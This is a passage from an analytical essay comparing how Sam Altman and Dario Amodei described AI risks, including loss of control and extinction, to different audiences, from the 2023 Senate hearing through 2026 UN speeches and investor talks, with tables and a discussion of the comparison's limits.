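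Slowing down would also be expensive. Ghaffary and Forgash report that Anthropic had commitments of nearly $901 billion, most of them for computing power and chips, with about $71 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year. Anthropic could use some of those machines to serve customers while it delayed a new model, but it would still have to make its payments on schedule. Amodei also told Dimon's audience that paying for computing power was one of the main reasons for going public now, which supports Karpf's argument that the share sale and the slowdown conflict.

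In the second essay Amodei went further than he had at the UN. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced that the company had voluntarily taken first steps towards five principles he wants in law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would know he had to stop. The only step Anthropic had said it would take whatever its rivals did was to give evaluators full employee-like access. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators weren't getting this access, which OpenAI had also promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

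### Altman in September 2026

Altman replied to Amodei's essay the day it appeared. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and that the need to slow down had been "a primary topic of discussions" at the company in recent weeks.

In early September, around the time of the GPT-6 Astra launch, he had said that AI had "all gone quite well so far". If his reply was accurate, OpenAI was probably discussing a slowdown when he said this.

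The two remarks are compatible, since a leader can be pleased with how AI development has gone so far and still want to slow it before a riskier stage. But someone who heard only the cheerful remark would not have guessed that the company was seriously discussing a slowdown.

By 23 September he was warning the Security Council about loss of control. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he also said the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" merely because the benefits seemed too great to justify slowing down.

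| Altman, September 2026 | Mechanism? | How bad? | Probability or date? | Own company? | Who raised it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks before the ministers' meeting | No | "All gone quite well so far" | No | No | Not reported |
| Reply to Amodei, 12 September | No | No | No | Yes: OpenAI will admit evaluators | Amodei |
| UN speech, 23 September | Yes: progress too fast for people to intervene | People lose control of the future | Only other people's estimates | Yes: OpenAI can slow down | Altman, at a meeting on AI's dangers |

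The first and last rows differ even though Altman gave the two speeches less than three weeks apart. The difference is hard to explain by the type of audience, because he was addressing government representatives both times. He even used the same line about avoiding blind optimism in both speeches.

The news had changed. Jacob Coxon had quit the industry with a public accusation, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks these events meant the public would be receptive to Amodei's worries, and notes that Demis Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported him. It is much safer for a chief executive to join a consensus on a slowdown than to call for one first, when investors may ask what is wrong with his company.

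This favours a version of the self-interest view in which a leader pays more attention to his rivals than to his audience. It also fits a leader who sincerely believed what he said but had been waiting for others to say it too.

### Altman in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 Lex Fridman asked Altman about the argument that AI would kill everyone, and Altman said there was "some chance of that". Eight weeks later, under oath in the Senate, he said his worst fear was "significant harm to the world".

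On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published the statement. Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, also signed it.

The statement is blunt about the severity of the risk, but it gives no mechanism, probability or date and doesn't mention any company's models. It also doesn't mention loss of control, so it could apply equally to a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help or a system that nobody could switch off.

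Altman had passed up a chance to say the same thing to senators when Blumenthal read him his own 2015 warning. He had already discussed extinction with Fridman, so it is hard to believe that he began to worry about it only in the following two weeks.

At the hearing he asked the senators for a licensing agency, and he later signed a public statement about extinction that was certain to reach them within days. He would not have signed it if he had been trying to keep extinction off their minds. This counts against the downplaying account, which holds that he avoided the word "extinction" at the hearing because the senators could regulate him.

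The wording put to Altman explains the differences better than the setting or date does. When Fridman brought up the death of all humans, Altman agreed that it was possible. At the hearing, his answers followed the senators' wording, whether they asked about jobs or escaping models. He later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which used the word "extinction". His answers varied as much within the one morning of the hearing as they did between March and May, so the move from a podcast to a hearing may have had no effect of its own.

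Altman also signed alongside his main rivals. An executive who, speaking only for himself, tells senators that his product might end humanity invites them to ask why he is selling it, but when his rivals sign the same sentence, the question applies to the whole industry. Both then and in September 2026, Altman gave his starkest warnings after or alongside others, though two cases are weak evidence of a pattern.

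### What can still go wrong with a matched comparison

All three comparisons cover only two men, both of whom had asked for some kind of regulation, so Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg might behave quite differently. The September comparisons also include no remarks by either man from a product launch, so they can't show whether a launch makes a chief executive quieter about danger.

Between Anthropic's prospectus and the talk with Dimon, the midterm elections forced investors to rethink what AI companies were worth, according to NDTV Profit, and Nvidia abruptly lost its chief executive. If Amodei sounded more soothing on 13 November, he may have been trying to calm a nervous market, and he might have said more to the same investors in a better month.

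The tables also rest on judgement. At the UN, Amodei warned that models' abilities might grow faster than their developers' control. The table lists this as a partial mechanism because he didn't explain how control would fail. A more generous reader would count it as a full one, and then the speech would differ from the essay mainly in having no date. The entries for the investor talks depend on short news reports, whose writers may have left out a warning because Amodei had given it so often.

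Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. Its founders set it up largely to make AI safe, and its customers and recruits know this. In the second essay, Amodei describes asking new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Anthropic's investors may expect to hear remarks about losing control of AI that would alarm Microsoft's shareholders. Telling investors about the danger probably hurts Amodei less than it would any of his rivals, and never mentioning it might hurt him more.
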